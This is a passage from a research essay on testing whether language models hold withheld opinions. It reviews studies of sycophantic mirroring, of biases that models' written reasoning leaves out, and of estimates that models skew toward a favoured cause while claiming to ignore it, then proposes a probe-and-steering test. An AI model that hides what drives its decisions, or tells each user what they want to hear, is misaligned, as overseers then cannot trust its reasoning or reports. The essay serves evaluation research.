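Arguing with an assistant gets around refusals. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the conversations in which the user asked for its opinion, but no assistant refused in more than about 1% of the arguments. However, most assistants tended to give in to the user, and an assistant that ends up agreeing with both tenants and landlords has not revealed a withheld opinion on rents.

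An assistant classed as mirroring might still have a weak opinion. Suppose it concedes to the tenants on the second turn but holds out against the landlords until the fifth. Nogueira and colleagues use only the last reply in their main results, so they would record this as mirroring. They also ignore the verdict from the undecided user's conversation when assigning that class, although it is the most informative verdict for detecting a weak opinion. Each verdict comes from a single conversation, since 38 topics, three users and two versions make exactly the 228 conversations they report per assistant. An experimenter looking for a lean on rents should run the undecided user's conversation a hundred times and count how often the assistant sides with caps.

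### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A more sensitive approach is to change one detail of a task and see whether the model's decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this for decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested details that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one of them, such as religious affiliation. The tested model then decided on both versions and wrote out its reasoning.

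For a given detail, let *b* be the number of applications accepted only in the first version and *c* the number accepted only in the second. If the detail has no effect, *b* and *c* should be about equal. McNemar's test compares them with

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and ignores the applications on which both versions got the same decision. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of details they tested. They called an influence unverbalised if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

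All seven models had at least one such influence. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Instead, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

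Arcuschin and colleagues also planted 40 biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt and told it to keep them out of its reasoning. Their method found 34 of them and got the direction right each time. It is harder to be sure that a rewritten application differs in only one respect. A model checking quality rejected 42% of the suggested details because the two versions of the application differed in other ways.

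This design works for policies too. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 pairs of housing studies that have the same methods but opposite conclusions. In 60 pairs it recommends publishing only the study that favours rent caps, and in 30 only the one that favours vouchers. This gives χ² = (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 0.16% of the time. The lean is only 3 percentage points, too small to notice from reading a few reviews.

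Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used a task in which the model shouldn't care about the answer at all. They asked for an estimate of some obscure quantity, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet under which a good cause would get a donation if the estimate came out above a threshold, and a bad cause if it didn't. In half of the prompts the causes were the other way round. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. If *p* is the actual share,

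bias = 2(p − 0.5)

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90% of their estimates fell on the good side of the threshold. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started from 54 million spots and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, just below a threshold of 40 million. The summary of its reasoning included several statements that the model was ignoring the bet.

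To test for an opinion on rents, an experimenter could direct the donation to a campaign for rent caps on one side of the threshold and to a campaign for vouchers on the other. The request is about giraffes, so the model has little reason to refuse or to produce a balanced summary. A strong result would still need careful interpretation, because a model may respond to quite trivial considerations in such a task. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. Betley and colleagues point out that a bias of zero could mean either that the model has no preference or that its preference doesn't affect its estimates.

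### When preferences predict behaviour

A model's preferences seem to show up in some kinds of behaviour but not others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities in pairs, then tested whether the resulting rankings predicted what the models did in separate conversations.

The rankings predicted almost perfectly which of two entities a model would advise a user to donate to, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But asking which entity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation, and the prompt acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. A harder test was whether the models did better work for entities they preferred. Slama and colleagues told the models that right answers to reading questions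 would earn a donation for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when the donation would go to an entity they preferred, but by less than a percentage point. One showed some sign of the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. The researchers detected no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but that experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals about the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 1% to 2% for the most-preferred quarter. For these three, a claim to be neutral was some evidence of dislike. An experimenter could check whether the same is true of policies by comparing how often a model refuses to help with a leaflet for rent caps and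 with one for vouchers.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found no effect of a model's preferences on the quality of its work. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, including policies, and the utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the entries. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

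Zhou and Ackerman ruled out the possibility that this result arose because the judges couldn't tell good work from slightly better work. They added a plea for extra effort to some of the prompts, and those entries won 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. The models could therefore vary the quality of their work in ways the judges could detect, but the models' own rankings of outcomes made little or no difference.

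Other work also finds that the connection is uneven. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers about their preferences to predict the last round of economic games. The errors were most consistent for the models' own payoffs, while those for partners' payoffs and the environment varied with the game and the model. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that broad personality traits predict specific behaviour weakly even in people, and contrast them with questions about whether someone intends to do a particular thing.

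A test for withheld opinions should therefore measure a model's judgements about the disputed subject itself, such as the marks it gives to essays on rent. Promising the model that a good essay will earn money for rent caps would probably reveal nothing, even if the model consistently chose caps over vouchers.

### A proposed test

The design proposed below combines the controls from earlier experiments with behavioural measures. It applies to one model, in one language, in its default role.

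The experimenter starts with topics on which the model openly states a view, and keeps those where it takes the same side in at least nine out of ten variations of wording and answer format. The threshold is high because the questionnaire results show how easily an answer can change. For each topic, the experimenter writes a statement in favour and a statement against, presents both in several formats, and labels each by whether the model agrees with it. Pairing opposing statements balances the two labels within each topic. The experimenter takes the hidden state from the end of the user's text to limit the influence of an upcoming refusal.

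If the model openly takes the left-wing side on most of the 200 topics, a probe could do well by detecting what left-wing people think, and this confound is harder to remove. The experimenter needs to test the probe separately on topics where the model takes the right-wing side or disagrees with most people. Without enough of these topics, this design can't distinguish the model's stance from that of the group it usually agrees with.

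The experimenter then holds out whole topics from training and tests the probe on them, along with null probes and a probe trained on a text encoder's output.

The experimenter next chooses a set of topics on which the model declines to take a side, for example 40 questions including one on rent caps. The experimenter records the probe's prediction for each topic before measuring any behaviour, which prevents them from trying several layers and prompts and keeping the one that happens to match the model's behaviour. "No lean" has to be a possible prediction, with cut-offs chosen on the training topics.

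The behavioural measures should include at least two different kinds of task, such as marking essays and the bet about giraffe spots. People from both sides of the debate should check that the essays for each policy are equally good. The experimenter should also run the same tasks on topics where the model states its view. If the model doesn't give higher marks to essays for policies it openly supports, the experimenter can't expect its marks to reveal which policies it supports without saying so.

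The last step is steering, in which the experimenter adds the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model marks essays on the withheld topics, then repeats this with 100 random directions of the same length. If the probe's direction were no better than a random one, it would have about a 1 in 101 chance of shifting the marks further towards the expected side than all 100 did. Steering should not change the marks for essays on unrelated subjects. If it does, the direction may just make the model give higher marks in general.

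The table shows how to interpret the main patterns of results.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| On omitted topics with stated views, the probe does no better than the encoder or the null probes | The probe has not found the model's stance, and its readings on withheld topics mean little |
| The model's marks don't favour even the policies it openly supports | The behavioural measure doesn't work for this model, so the test can't confirm or rule out a withheld opinion |
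| Behaviour leans to the predicted side, and steering shifts it | The model has a withheld opinion, the probe detects it, and the direction can influence the model's judgements |
| Behaviour leans to the predicted side, but steering has no effect | The model has a withheld opinion that the probe can decode, but it may use other directions to act on it |
| Behaviour leans, but not to the predicted side | The model has a withheld opinion that the probe misses |
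| The probe predicts a side, but behaviour favours neither, with or without steering | The probe has probably found an association or someone else's view |
| The probe predicts a side and steering shifts behaviour, but unsteered behaviour favours neither | The direction can create a lean, but there is no sign that the model has one of its own |
| The probe predicts no lean and behaviour favours neither side | The model has no withheld opinion large enough for the test to detect |

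A single topic can't show that the probe works, because a guess has an even chance of being correct. Suppose the model's behaviour leans left or right on 20 of the 40 withheld topics. A probe that guessed at random would be correct on 15 or more of those 20 only about 2% of the time. But if the model leans left on 16 of the 20, always predicting left gives 16 correct answers without using the hidden states. To beat that score, the probe has to identify at least one of the four topics on which the model leans right.

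### Screening many topics

Even a good test produces false findings when an experimenter applies it to many topics and the model holds a real opinion on only a few of them. Suppose a model has a withheld view on 10 out of 100 topics. The test detects 80% of real opinions (its power) and has a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Topics | Test finds an opinion | Test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real withheld view | 10 | 8 | 2 |
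| No withheld view | 90 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Total | 100 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

The test reports 12.5 opinions on average, of which 8 are real, so 64% of its findings are correct. A reader who knew only the false-positive rate might have expected 95%. In general, if π is the share of topics with a real withheld view,

share of findings that are real = (π × power) / [π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

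Nobody knows π for any model, and the share of findings that are correct depends heavily on it. If the model held a real view on only 2 of the 100 topics, the test would report on average 1.6 real opinions and 4.9 false ones, so only about a quarter of its findings would be correct.

Fixing the probe's predictions in advance and counting a lean only when it matches the predicted side removes about half of the false positives, because chance leans go either way. If the probe also picks the right side on every real opinion, there are 8 real findings and 2.25 false ones, so 78% of the findings are correct.

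The experimenter could instead use a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by the 100 topics, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their list of details, gives a false-positive rate of 0.05% per topic and almost no false findings. But with the same number of essays, power would fall from 80% to about 25%, so the test would miss seven or eight of the ten real opinions. Restoring 80% power would take about 2.4 times as many essays.

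It may take less work to repeat the test only on the topics that passed. If the second test has the same power and false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 6.4 of the real opinions and 0.2 of the false ones will pass both, so 97% of the remaining findings will be correct. The errors won't be independent if the experimenter reuses the essays. If the essays for rent caps are slightly better written, the model will give them higher marks both times. The second test therefore needs new essays by different writers, or a different task.
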